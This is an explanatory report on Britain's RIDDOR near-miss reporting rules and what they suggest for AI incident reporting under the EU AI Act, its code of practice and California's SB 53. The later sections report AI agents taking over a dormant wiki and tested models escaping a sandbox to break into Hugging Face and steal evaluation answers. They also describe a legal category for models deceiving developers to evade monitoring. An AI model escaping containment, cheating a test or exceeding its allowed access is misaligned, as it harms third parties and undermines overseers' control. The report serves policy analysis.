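# RIDDOR's dangerous-occurrence reporting as a model for AI incident reporting

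## What does RIDDOR require when nobody has been hurt?

The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR) are the British law that requires employers and others in charge of work premises to tell a regulator when work has killed or injured someone or made them ill. They must also report certain events that harmed nobody, legally termed "dangerous occurrences", such as a crane toppling into an empty yard or a train passing a red signal and stopping in time. Anyone who wants AI companies to report their close calls has the same problem as RIDDOR's drafters, who had to define in advance, in words a court can apply, which harmless failures must be reported.

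The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives ministers the power to make regulations such as RIDDOR. A 1985 version was followed by *The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 1995* (1995), which came into force in April 1996. In November 2011 an independent review of safety law found the reporting categories needlessly complicated, according to *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026) from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of safety at work. The current text, *The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* (2013), replaced the 1995 version on 1 October 2013. It applies in Great Britain and to offshore oil and gas. Northern Ireland has its own similar rules.

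Besides dangerous occurrences, RIDDOR covers deaths, listed serious injuries such as amputations and most fractures, injuries that keep a worker from normal duties for more than seven days, injuries that send a member of the public to hospital, certain occupational diseases, and some gas incidents. Reports go to the authority that enforces safety law at the workplace. The Office of Rail and Road receives reports for railways, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation receives some others. Local authorities cover shops, hotels and most offices (HSE, *A guide to the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations*, 2012), and HSE covers most other workplaces.

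### Near misses and dangerous occurrences

In ordinary safety language, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A dangerous occurrence is a much narrower category. Under regulation 2 of the 2013 Regulations, the event must arise out of or in connection with work, belong to a class described in Schedule 2, and happen in the kind of place to which that part of the Schedule applies. An event that is not listed in the Schedule need not be reported as a dangerous occurrence, even if it nearly killed someone.

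HSE gives a case that shows how much this can leave out. On a British tunnelling project, workers were maintaining the cutterhead of a boring machine, underground and in compressed air, when water burst into the small chamber. They had to carry out an emergency decompression to escape. HSE considers that both the flooding and the decompression carried a serious risk of harm, and yet RIDDOR did not require a report of this type of incident. Paragraph 42 of Schedule 2 does cover an inrush of water, but only at a mine. (HSE proposed in 2026 to add tunnels.)

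Not every dangerous occurrence is a near miss, either. In some, somebody is hurt, as in the explosions covered by paragraph 7 that leave a person needing first aid. Others are hard to think of as close calls. For example, a train striking a cow is a dangerous occurrence even if the train is undamaged.

HSE's guidance can confuse readers because it uses "dangerous occurrence" in its everyday sense, which is broader than the legal one. *Types of reportable incidents* describes a dangerous occurrence as a work-related event that "could risk harm to others" and adds that not all of these need reporting. Legally, an event is a dangerous occurrence only if it falls within Schedule 2.

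### The duty, step by step

Regulation 7 of the 2013 Regulations requires the "responsible person" to follow the reporting procedure when there is a dangerous occurrence. The regulation is a single sentence, and nearly all the detail is elsewhere.

If the event involved an employee, the responsible person is that employee's employer. If it involved a self-employed person, a member of the public or nobody in particular, the responsible person is whoever controlled the premises at the time through running a business or other undertaking there. Some industries have their own rules. The operator reports events at a mine, quarry or pipeline, and the diving contractor reports those on a diving project. A worker who saw the event has no duty under RIDDOR and should not use the form. HSE's *RIDDOR explained* directs workers and members of the public to a separate channel for raising concerns.

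The duty to report does not depend on fault. The event need only be attributable to the way the work was done, the equipment or substances in use, or the condition of the premises. HSE points out that an accident can be reportable even if nobody broke the law and nobody was clearly to blame.

After a dangerous occurrence, the responsible person must notify the authority "by the quickest practicable means without delay", then send a report in an approved form within 10 days of the incident (10 working days for most offshore dangerous occurrences). The same procedure applies after a death or an amputation. An injury that only keeps someone off normal work for more than a week has a 15-day deadline and requires no urgent notification, so a scaffold collapse that hurts nobody must be reported sooner.

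RIDDOR sets extra requirements for mines and quarries. The operator must also notify the person nominated by the workers' representative bodies, if there is one, and send that person the report within seven days. After a dangerous occurrence, nobody may disturb the site until three clear days after the notification or until inspectors have visited, whichever comes first. There are exceptions for safety and, under certain conditions, for keeping the site running. This restriction does not apply to dangerous occurrences at factories or on building sites.

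What the responsible person has to write down is modest. For an event without injuries, the record consists of:

- the date and time
- the place
- a brief description of the circumstances
- the date of the first notification or report
- the method used to make it

HSE or the rail regulator can approve further particulars. The responsible person must keep the entry for at least three years and send the authority extracts on demand. The online form, HSE's *Report of a Dangerous Occurrence*, also has a space for further information. HSE suggests using it for details such as the events that led up to the occurrence, the part people played, the machinery and substances involved, and any action taken to prevent a repeat. The report is a first account by the people on the spot. RIDDOR does not require a full investigation within ten days, which would often be impossible.

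Failure to report is a crime under section 33(1) of the 1974 Act, which covers breaches of regulations made under it. RIDDOR itself contains no offences and sets no fine.

Regulation 16 provides a defence for a responsible person who can prove that they were unaware of what had happened and had taken "all reasonable steps" to be made aware of it in time. To use this defence, a company whose staff hide close calls from management must show that it had a working way of finding out about them. The defence covers only ignorance of the event, so a manager who knew that a scaffold had collapsed but had never read Schedule 2 could not rely on it.

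Except at offshore sites, RIDDOR does not require people to report a dangerous occurrence that must already be notified under certain laws on nuclear installations, merchant shipping, ionising radiation, electricity supply or civil aviation. HSE can also grant written exemptions if it is satisfied that nobody's health and safety will be harmed as a result.

When HSE receives a report, it assesses the risk described and whether action by a regulator could make a difference, and passes the report to the right authority. Inspectors can respond with anything from advice to an enforcement notice, and can start or recommend a prosecution. HSE also combines the data with other sources to look for existing and emerging risks, although it says injury reports are especially useful for this. The Regulations do not require HSE to investigate or publish any given report. HSE warns that people who file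 the online form will get no confirmation other than a notification number.

### What sets off a report

Schedule 2 has 87 paragraphs in six parts, arranged by place.

| Part | Where it applies | Paragraphs | One of its entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All workplaces | 22 | Collapse of a substantial part of a scaffold more than 5 metres high |
| 2 | All workplaces except offshore | 5 | Collapse of falsework, the temporary structure that holds up a permanent one during building |
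| 3 | Mines | 19 | Any outbreak of fire below ground |
| 4 | Quarries | 7 | Sinking of any water-borne craft |
| 5 | Railways, tramways and similar systems | 21 | Derailment of a passenger train |
| 6 | Offshore workplaces | 13 | A person's fall into water from more than 2 metres |

Sixty of the 87 paragraphs apply only to mines, quarries, transport systems or offshore sites. An ordinary factory has the other 27 to check, but it can ignore several of those, such as the ones on diving and oil wells.

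For someone thinking of copying the list, a more useful way to sort it than by place is by how much the responsible person has to work out before knowing whether to report. The entries then fall into roughly four kinds, though many mix two.

Some dangerous occurrences are defined by the event alone. If lifting equipment collapses or overturns, that is a dangerous occurrence regardless of who was nearby or whether a driver or software had the controls. The same applies to the trapping of a diver and the derailment of a passenger train. Even these entries need some interpretation. For example, the failure of a load-bearing part of a crane also counts, but HSE's *Dangerous occurrences* limits "failure" to mechanical breakdown in normal operation, which leaves out accidental damage. The Schedule itself excludes lifting accessories such as chains and slings. The 1995 version listed specific types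 of lifting machine, including fork lift trucks and pile-driving rigs more than 7 metres high, but the 2013 version replaced the list with the general phrase "any lifting equipment".

RIDDOR sets measurable thresholds for some of the incidents that must be reported even when nobody has been hurt. Contact with an uninsulated overhead line is reportable if the voltage exceeds 200 volts. The collapse of a structure during construction work is reportable if more than 5 tonnes of material falls. A sudden, uncontrolled release of flammable gas is reportable at 10 kilograms inside a building and at 500 kilograms in the open air. A fire is reportable if it stops the plant, or normal work in the premises, for more than 24 hours.

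Numerical thresholds like these are easy to apply, but some measure danger only indirectly. The 24-hour rule measures disruption. A frightening fire is not reportable under paragraph 25 if staff put it out in time to restart the line the same evening, but a less dramatic one is reportable if it ruins a machine that is hard to repair. Under paragraph 4, fires with an electrical cause are also reportable if they create a significant risk of death. Thresholds also need rules for measurement. For electrical fires, HSE counts the time a repair would have taken, even if the firm installed a replacement and was running again within the day, but not the time an engineer spends travelling to a remote site. For flammable releases, HSE does not expect detailed calculations, and the firm should report if the quantity was probably over the limit.

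Some entries in RIDDOR's list of dangerous occurrences require a judgement of potential harm, because the event is reportable only if it meets a further condition about danger. The failure of a closed vessel in a pressure system is reportable if it "could cause the death of any person". An escape of a substance is reportable if the substance could cause personal injury. Entries differ in the harm they specify (death, a serious injury or any injury) and in how likely it must be ("could", "likely" or "a significant risk"). Paragraph 83, on offshore installations, requires judging both whether an occurrence had the potential for a collision with a vessel and whether that collision might have jeopardised the installation's structure.

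HSE says that reporting "does not require complex analysis". A site manager should quickly make a reasonable judgement about whether the incident caused a real risk of harm, so that valuable information is not lost. For escaped substances, HSE suggests considering what the substance was, how much got out, how it spread, and whether people were or could foreseeably have been exposed to a significant risk. Occasionally the guidance gives a more definite test. Paragraph 10, for example, covers incidents that could have released a biological agent "likely to cause severe human infection or illness", which HSE interprets as the agents in two official hazard groups. Most entries of this kind have no such list, so two careful managers could reach different answers about the same burst pipe.

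Some dangerous occurrences involve **a safeguard that failed or had to operate**. These are the most interesting entries for near-miss reporting because the state of the safeguard triggers the report, even if there was no accident. For example, industrial radiography equipment exposes a radioactive source and then returns it to a shielded position. If a malfunction stops the source from returning by the normal means, that is a dangerous occurrence, and HSE says it is reportable whether or not anyone was exposed, unless the law on ionising radiation already requires a report. A malfunction of breathing apparatus in a test immediately before use is also reportable, even though the test caught it, if the same fault in use would have put the wearer at significant risk.

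The use of a safeguard can also be reportable, even when it works. A blowout preventer seals an oil or gas well when fluid starts to flow out of control. If it comes into operation because normal control procedures have failed, that is reportable even if it seals the well perfectly. At mines, reportable events include any use of emergency escape apparatus other than for training and practice, and people leaving a place under the mine's escape plan because of smoke, even if it turns out that there was no fire.

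The Schedule applies the opposite rule to an accidental explosion at a licensed explosives site, which need not be reported if a fail-safe device or a safe system of work kept everyone out of danger. The explosives rule treats a barrier that held as evidence that the system worked, while the well rule treats it as a sign that the crew was down to its last safeguard, which a regulator might well want to know.

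One duty in RIDDOR goes further than anything in Schedule 2 because it covers dangerous conditions even when no event has occurred. Under regulation 11, registered gas engineers must report a gas fitting if its design, installation or servicing is likely to cause a death, a loss of consciousness or a trip to hospital through leaking gas or fumes. They must report it within 14 days of having enough information to decide that it qualifies. The duty extends to domestic premises.

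### A crane touches a power line

Suppose a mobile crane is lifting steel on a building site when its jib touches a live overhead line. The driver stays in the cab, the power trips, and nobody is hurt.

The event plainly arises out of work. Paragraph 3 then applies if plant or equipment unintentionally touched an uninsulated line with a voltage above 200 volts. HSE gives contact between a mobile crane and an overhead line as one of its examples. Nobody has to estimate whether the driver might have died, because the drafters settled that question when they listed this type of event.

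If the driver works for a crane-hire firm, the firm is the responsible person. If the driver is self-employed, the duty falls on whoever controls the site, probably the main contractor. The responsible person must notify HSE without delay and send a report within 10 days of the contact. The report need not establish why the jib was there. If the driver told nobody and the firm never found out, the firm has a defence only if it had taken all reasonable steps to learn of such incidents.

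Paragraph 3 still applies if the jib never touches the line but comes close enough to cause an electrical discharge. If the jib swings to within a metre of the line before the driver stops it, and there is no discharge, RIDDOR doesn't require a report, even though a sensible site manager would call that a serious near miss and change how the site works.

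## How well has the duty worked in Britain?

The crane-hire firm in that example might not send its report. HSE estimates that employers report only about half of the injuries they should, and it gives no estimate for dangerous occurrences. Most of the evidence comes from HSE, which runs the system, and is more about how people use the forms than about whether the forms make anyone safer.

Regulation 20 of *The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* requires the government to review the rules from time to time and publish its conclusions. HSE published reviews in October 2018 and October 2023. For these, it analysed its own data and a sample of reports, interviewed people inside and outside HSE, and surveyed local authorities. These methods are good at finding where people get confused, but they cannot measure how many accidents reporting has prevented.

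The 2018 review recommended a narrower duty to report injuries to the public, a longer list of diseases and clearer guidance. It made no recommendation about the list of dangerous occurrences in Schedule 2. The 2023 review rejected the narrower duty, which would have cut the number of reports without addressing why unnecessary ones were made. It also recommended that HSE consider revising Schedule 2, in case serious warning events were going unreported.

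From 7 April to 7 July 2026, HSE consulted on changes. In August it had still not posted a response on its consultation page, and the wider government would also have to agree to any change in the law.

### Missing reports and unnecessary ones

HSE counted 94,632 RIDDOR reports in 2024/25. Most were for injuries, including 59,219 non-fatal injuries to employees. HSE publishes a separate yearly table of dangerous occurrences, but its consultation gave no total for them, so a reader of the proposals cannot tell whether the extra reports HSE expects would be a small or large increase.

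According to HSE's *RIDDOR Background Quality Report* (2025), employers report "around a half" of the non-fatal injuries to employees that they should. HSE bases this estimate on the Labour Force Survey, a household survey in which workers describe their own injuries. The survey's injury questions match RIDDOR's categories, so HSE can estimate how many workers had an injury that their employer should have reported, and compare that number with the number of reports it received.

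Dividing the number of reports by the survey's headline total would make the reporting rate look much lower than it is, because most of the injuries in that total were not reportable. HSE (2025) used the survey to estimate that 680,000 workers were injured in 2024/25, more than eleven times the number of reported employee injuries. HSE explains that this estimate covers injuries of any severity, whether or not the worker took time off.

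HSE cannot repeat this exercise for dangerous occurrences. The survey relies on answers from people who were hurt, so it misses events such as an overnight scaffold collapse that injures nobody. HSE once checked employers' reports from the first half of 2012 by contacting the injured person in each sampled case, which has the same limitation. More than half of dangerous occurrences may reach the regulator, because a fallen crane is hard to hide and offshore operators tend to employ people who know the Schedule. But the share may also be lower than for injuries, because an event that hurts nobody produces no sick note, no compensation claim and often no witness outside the firm.

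HSE also receives reports that do not qualify. In 2024/25 there were 7,742 of them, or 8.2% of all reports. HSE has not systematically researched the reasons, but *Annex 1*, the consultation's cost analysis, gives explanations based on its officials' experience. Schools report children who hurt themselves in the playground. Employers mistake an ordinary injury for a listed one, or report as a legal precaution. Injured people and their relatives fill in a form meant for employers. Each of these reports takes up staff time and can leave HSE holding personal data that it has no legal reason to keep.

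Hazards Campaign/Greater Manchester Hazards (2026), who campaign for safer workplaces, argued in their consultation response that RIDDOR's main problem is under-reporting, not over-reporting. HSE's own figures support this. If employers report half of the injuries they should, roughly 59,000 employee injuries a year go unreported, compared with fewer than 8,000 unnecessary reports of every kind.

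### The list falls behind

HSE accepts that Schedule 2 no longer covers some important risks. The flooded tunnel described earlier is one example, and geothermal energy is another. The entry on wells covers only oil and gas wells, so a loss of control in a geothermal well is not reportable, even though HSE considers the hazard similar. Offshore wind farms are largely outside Part 6 because many of its entries refer to an "offshore installation", and the definition of that term excludes wind farms.

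In all three cases the drafters identified the right kind of event but tied it to the industry where they knew it, so it did not have to be reported when the same hazard arose elsewhere. HSE mostly proposes to name more industries. It would add tunnels, extend the wells entry to geothermal energy and widen the definition of an offshore installation. This should work until the same hazards arise in a new industry. It is also slow, as the current list dates from 2013 and HSE proposed these amendments only in 2026.

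In 2013 the government cut RIDDOR's list of diseases from 47 to six, plus some broader categories, which removed many entries that had produced few reports. One of the diseases it dropped was silicosis, an irreversible lung disease that comes from breathing in stone dust. When doctors began to see cases among people who make kitchen worktops from engineered stone, HSE had to rely mainly on a reporting scheme for chest specialists and on coroners' reports. The specialists report cases anonymously, so HSE could not tell which workshops to inspect, and coroners' reports arrive after a worker has died. HSE now wants to restore nine of the old diseases and add four new ones. A category that produces a handful of reports a year can still be worth having if inspectors can use those reports to find dangerous workplaces.

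### Wording that lets firms off

Some of the diving entries apply only if the event "causes a significant risk of personal injury to a diver". HSE proposes to delete this qualifier because it is "highly subjective" and duty holders often use it to avoid reporting. For example, if a diver's air supply fails and the backup works, the contractor can decide that the risk was not significant, and nobody outside the firm is likely to check.

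HSE does not say how many incidents have gone unreported in this way. It expects the deletion to add only five to ten reports a year, so the practice may be common among diving contractors, but it involves few incidents.

At the same time, HSE wants to add qualifiers elsewhere. It would make firms report an object that falls from a building under construction or demolition, but only if the fall could have caused serious harm. HSE fears large numbers of reports without this condition, presumably because every dropped bolt would count. It proposes a similar condition for construction plant that overturns. The drafting still needs work, because HSE describes the threshold for both entries as a death or a "specified injury" (one on a list of serious injuries) in one place and as a death alone in another. A falling brick that could break someone's arm but not kill them would be reportable only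 under the first wording.

HSE doesn't explain why site managers would apply "could cause" more honestly than diving contractors have applied "significant risk". "Could" is a lower threshold, which should help, but the firm would still be judging its own near miss. HSE probably treats the two differently because it can handle reports of every diving incident but not of every dropped object. Its estimates for the proposed changes support this.

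| Proposed change to Schedule 2 | Extra reports expected each year |
|---|---|
| Dropped objects (new) | 400 to 500 |
| Structural collapse, clarified to include trenches | 200 to 300 |
| Overturned construction plant (new) | 50 to 100 |
| Offshore entries, extended to wind farms | 50 to 100 |
| Tunnels (new) | 6 to 12 |
| Hoses, pipes and other material that whips or uncoils (new) | 6 to 12 |
| Diving, without the qualifier | 5 to 10 |
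| Quarries | 5 to 10 |
| Mines | 2 to 5 |
| Wells, extended to geothermal | 1 to 5 |

Dropped objects would account for about half of the new reports even with the qualifier. Tunnels and wells, HSE's examples of its blind spots, would together add about a dozen reports a year.

### What a report costs

HSE estimates that a RIDDOR report takes a firm about 23.5 minutes: 10 to gather the material, 11 to fill in the form and 2.5 to file a copy. This excludes time spent investigating the incident, since HSE assumes the firm would investigate anyway. An average report costs about £31, including staff time at HSE and local authorities. The proposed changes to Schedule 2 would produce about 890 extra reports a year, at a cost of about £27,000.

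HSE has no evidence on how long a dangerous-occurrence form takes to complete, so it used the average time for all reports, most of which are about injuries. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be small.

Learning the rules costs far more than following them. HSE assumes each business would spend an hour reading about the whole package of changes, which gives a one-off cost of between £11 million and £82 million. The higher figure assumes that all 2.6 million businesses in Great Britain would do so, which HSE doesn't expect. In a survey of 2,109 businesses for the 2018 review, only about 13% of those with fewer than 100 employees had gone out of their way to learn about the 2013 changes, compared with about 26% of those with 250 or more. The £11 million estimate is therefore more realistic, but only because most firms don't try to learn about changes to the rules,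 which probably reduces compliance.

### What respondents asked for

The Chartered Institute of Environmental Health is the professional body for environmental health officers, many of whom enforce safety law for local councils. On HSE's consultation form, it supported the entries on dropped objects, overturned plant and structural collapse, and ticked "don't know" for the other seven, including tunnels, diving and wells. It objected that overturned plant would be reportable on a building site but not on a farm, although many serious incidents happen in agriculture. It also wanted a separate category for falls from height into water, which RIDDOR already has for offshore workplaces. It opposed HSE's plan to remove injured people's contact details from the form because council investigators would take longer to reach injured visitors or members of the public.

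Hazards Campaign/Greater Manchester Hazards wanted RIDDOR to cover much more, including extreme heat, serious violence and sexual harassment at work. Some of the heat events they proposed, such as an evacuation or a loss of control of equipment because of high temperatures, fit the idea of a dangerous occurrence well. Their proposal on violence and harassment fits less well because it would apply only once someone had a diagnosed psychological injury, which makes it a form of injury reporting.

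The campaigners also complained that HSE had involved workers and trade unions too little. HSE's list of those it spoke to before the consultation includes its own specialists, other regulators and local authorities, but names no union. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, broadly welcomed the proposals as a modernisation in *HSE consultation on RIDDOR reform* and advised businesses to wait for the final rules before making substantive changes.

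### Do the reports prevent accidents?

HSE has not shown that dangerous-occurrence reports prevent accidents. In the consultation, it gives no example of a report that led to a change and prevented an accident. Its one case study is the tunnel flood, which nobody had to report. HSE also says it cannot predict how much harm the extra data would prevent. It warns that any effect on injury rates could be impossible to detect because so much else affects them, including new technology and an ageing workforce.

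The injury statistics don't settle the matter either. HSE notes that the rate of injuries employers report has been falling, and it reached 209 per 100,000 employees in 2024/25. But the survey's rate, 2,070 per 100,000 workers, is about the same as before the pandemic. The fall in reports could reflect fewer serious accidents or fewer employers reporting them.

It is easier to estimate how many injuries the reports would have to prevent to cover their cost. HSE did this break-even calculation for diseases but not for dangerous occurrences, because it could not say how many injuries each occurrence represents, but its figures allow a rough version. The extra dangerous-occurrence reports would cost about £240,000 over ten years, and HSE values an injury that keeps someone off work for more than a week at about £41,000. Preventing six such injuries in a decade, from nearly 9,000 reports, would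 cover the cost. Including the lower estimate of the cost of learning the new rules raises the number to about 270, although that cost also pays for the changes on diseases. For comparison, *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (Ingham, 2026) reports the total from HSE's latest statistics.

Reports will prevent few injuries if nobody acts on them. HSE passes about a third of the RIDDOR reports it handles to staff who consider further follow-up. Prospect, a union that represents HSE inspectors, found that HSE failed to carry out 389 mandatory investigations of deaths, serious injuries and diseases in 2021-22, compared with two in 2016-17, according to *Safety in the workplace*, an article by the law firm Fieldfisher. If HSE could not get to all of these, a scaffold collapse that hurt nobody probably had a poor chance of a visit. Hazards Campaign/Greater Manchester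 Hazards raised the same worry about HSE's capacity in 2026, and asked HSE to be more open about how it analyses RIDDOR data and how the reports affect its priorities.

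## Which AI near misses must already be reported by law?

RIDDOR already requires reports of some near misses that involve AI, because Schedule 2 mostly defines dangerous occurrences by what happened, whatever the cause. An overturned crane on a building site is a dangerous occurrence even if an AI system was controlling it. A chatbot giving a customer dangerous advice is not reportable under RIDDOR, because no entry in the Schedule covers bad advice.

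HSE's statement on AI and its remit says that most of the safety law it enforces sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so the law applies whatever technology an employer uses. RIDDOR is more prescriptive, but it also applies to the crane whatever technology is used. HSE regulates AI where it affects health and safety in the workplaces HSE oversees, and where it is used in the design and supply of workplace machinery. A model that leaks data or helps someone commit fraud generally falls to another regulator. HSE lists its RIDDOR consultation among its AI-related work for 2026/27, but none of the ten changes to Schedule 2 in the table above is about AI.

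AI can also reveal near misses that people would have overlooked. In April 2026 the government answered a parliamentary question about a data standard for near misses that AI cameras detect on industrial sites. The minister, Timms (2026), replied in *Technology* that RIDDOR applies however an incident is identified or recorded. A camera that logs many people walking too close to fork lift trucks therefore creates no new duty to report. But a firm whose camera recorded a scaffold collapse would struggle to argue that it could not have known.

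### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and running essential infrastructure, as well as some safety components of regulated products.

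Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline is normally 15 days after the provider (or in some cases the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report and finish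 it later. It must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. RIDDOR has a slightly similar rule against disturbing the site after a dangerous occurrence at a mine.

The phrase "reasonable likelihood" applies only to whether the AI system caused the harm, so it doesn't cover near misses. If a patient dies and an AI diagnostic tool was probably responsible, the provider can't wait for proof before reporting. But if the tool makes the same mistake and a nurse catches it in time, the phrase doesn't apply because no harm occurred.

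The European Commission's original proposal for the law, published in April 2021, also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead to" the listed harms. The adopted definition keeps only "leads to", so the nurse's catch, which could have been reportable under the proposal, isn't reportable.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls an event an "AI incident" if it results in actual harm and an "AI hazard" if developing or using AI is potentially harmful. Its definition of a *serious* AI incident closely resembles Article 3(49), so the deleted words covered roughly what the OECD calls serious hazards. The OECD's definitions don't require anyone to report incidents or hazards.

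The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* does not explain why the lawmakers dropped the words. It does say that limiting reports to serious incidents performs "an important filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive information that required no action from them. The lawmakers may have had a similar worry about volume, but that is a guess. The 2021 wording would also have had the weakness that HSE found in the diving entries, because every provider would have had to judge how bad its own near miss might have been.

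The Commission says the first purpose of Article 73 is to create an early warning system. The article can still provide early warning in a limited sense, because a report of the first death may prevent a second, but RIDDOR's drafters wanted the warning to come before anyone died.

### What the draft guidance adds

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and the consultation closed on 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published the final version.

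The draft defines indirect causation broadly. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, and a physician relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, which harms the patient. The misreading still counts as a cause, even though the physician chose the treatment. In another example, a system rates someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses them a loan. The Commission would exclude harm that results from users' unexpected errors or from uses the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

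The chain can be long, but it must end in harm. The draft has no category for near misses, though potential harm comes up in two places. A disruption of infrastructure can count as serious because it *might* result in an imminent threat to life, but only if the disruption has already happened and is irreversible. A widespread infringement can include conduct that is "likely to harm" people's collective interests, but the Commission says such an infringement triggers Article 73 only if it is also a serious incident.

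Older EU laws go further for essential services. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, requires the organisations it covers to report an incident that has caused severe operational disruption or is capable of causing it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive also covers incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services. A water company whose AI controller nearly shut down the supply may therefore have to report the incident. However, the duty falls on the water company and applies whether the fault lies in the AI or in a valve.

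Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices.

### When Article 73 takes effect

Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed other rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

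In practice, the duty probably has little to apply to yet. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include the test for whether a system is high-risk, have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems on the market before then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amending Regulation does not state how the delay affects Article 73, but it is hard to see how a provider could owe a report about a high-risk system before that test takes effect.

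Under the amendments, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will also usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Article 73 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. So if an AI-controlled crane topples into an empty yard in Birmingham today, it must be reported under RIDDOR's 2013 list, but the AI Act does not require a report of the same event in Berlin.

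### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers that sign it a way to show they comply.

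The code's Commitment 9 sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger these deadlines, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes for disruptions of critical infrastructure. Like Article 73, the commitment covers incidents whose cause is uncertain, but only if harm has occurred.

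Near misses do appear elsewhere in the code. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds three mentions. Signatories must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. They may also have to update the model report they give the AI Office because of such evidence, and they must use it when identifying new risks. A near miss could therefore reach the regulator indirectly, through an updated model report, but developers don't have to report each one. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission wants developers to keep records before anything serious happens because the evidence of what led up to an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of it.

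In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about its AI agents taking over a dormant German wiki. Hennis doubts that this met the legal definition, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed and property damage was slight. Under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to file. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the report arrived, and the Commission has not named the provision it was filed under, so the case is weak evidence of what the law requires.

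A more serious incident had already shown how uncertain the boundary is. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. The break-in did happen to Hugging Face, but it was a near miss in terms of the deaths and disasters that most AI reporting laws are concerned with.

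OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required a report. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably did not, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies to a model that escapes from a contained test and attacks real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

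*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU had been affected. A regulator that has to ask for the number probably isn't getting a full picture from the reports it receives. Even a perfectly drafted reporting duty depends on the developer noticing the incident. OpenAI said it learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026).

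### California's four incidents

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. They must report a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote as any of four things. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
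2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if it kills or injures somebody
4. a frontier model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The developer must report the incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events already on the list, so the risk alone doesn't make an event reportable.

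The first three categories in SB 53 all require harm. If a thief copies the complete weights of a frontier model, the first category does not require a report until somebody is hurt. The third category does not cover a model that escapes its developer's control for a week but injures no one.

Only the fourth category can cover a true near miss. It resembles the RIDDOR entries about safeguards, such as the one on blowout preventers, because it concerns strain on a protective system. But the blowout preventer entry calls for little judgement, while the developer of a deceptive model has to decide whether the model used deception, whether the test was designed to elicit it, and how far the event shows that catastrophic risk has risen.

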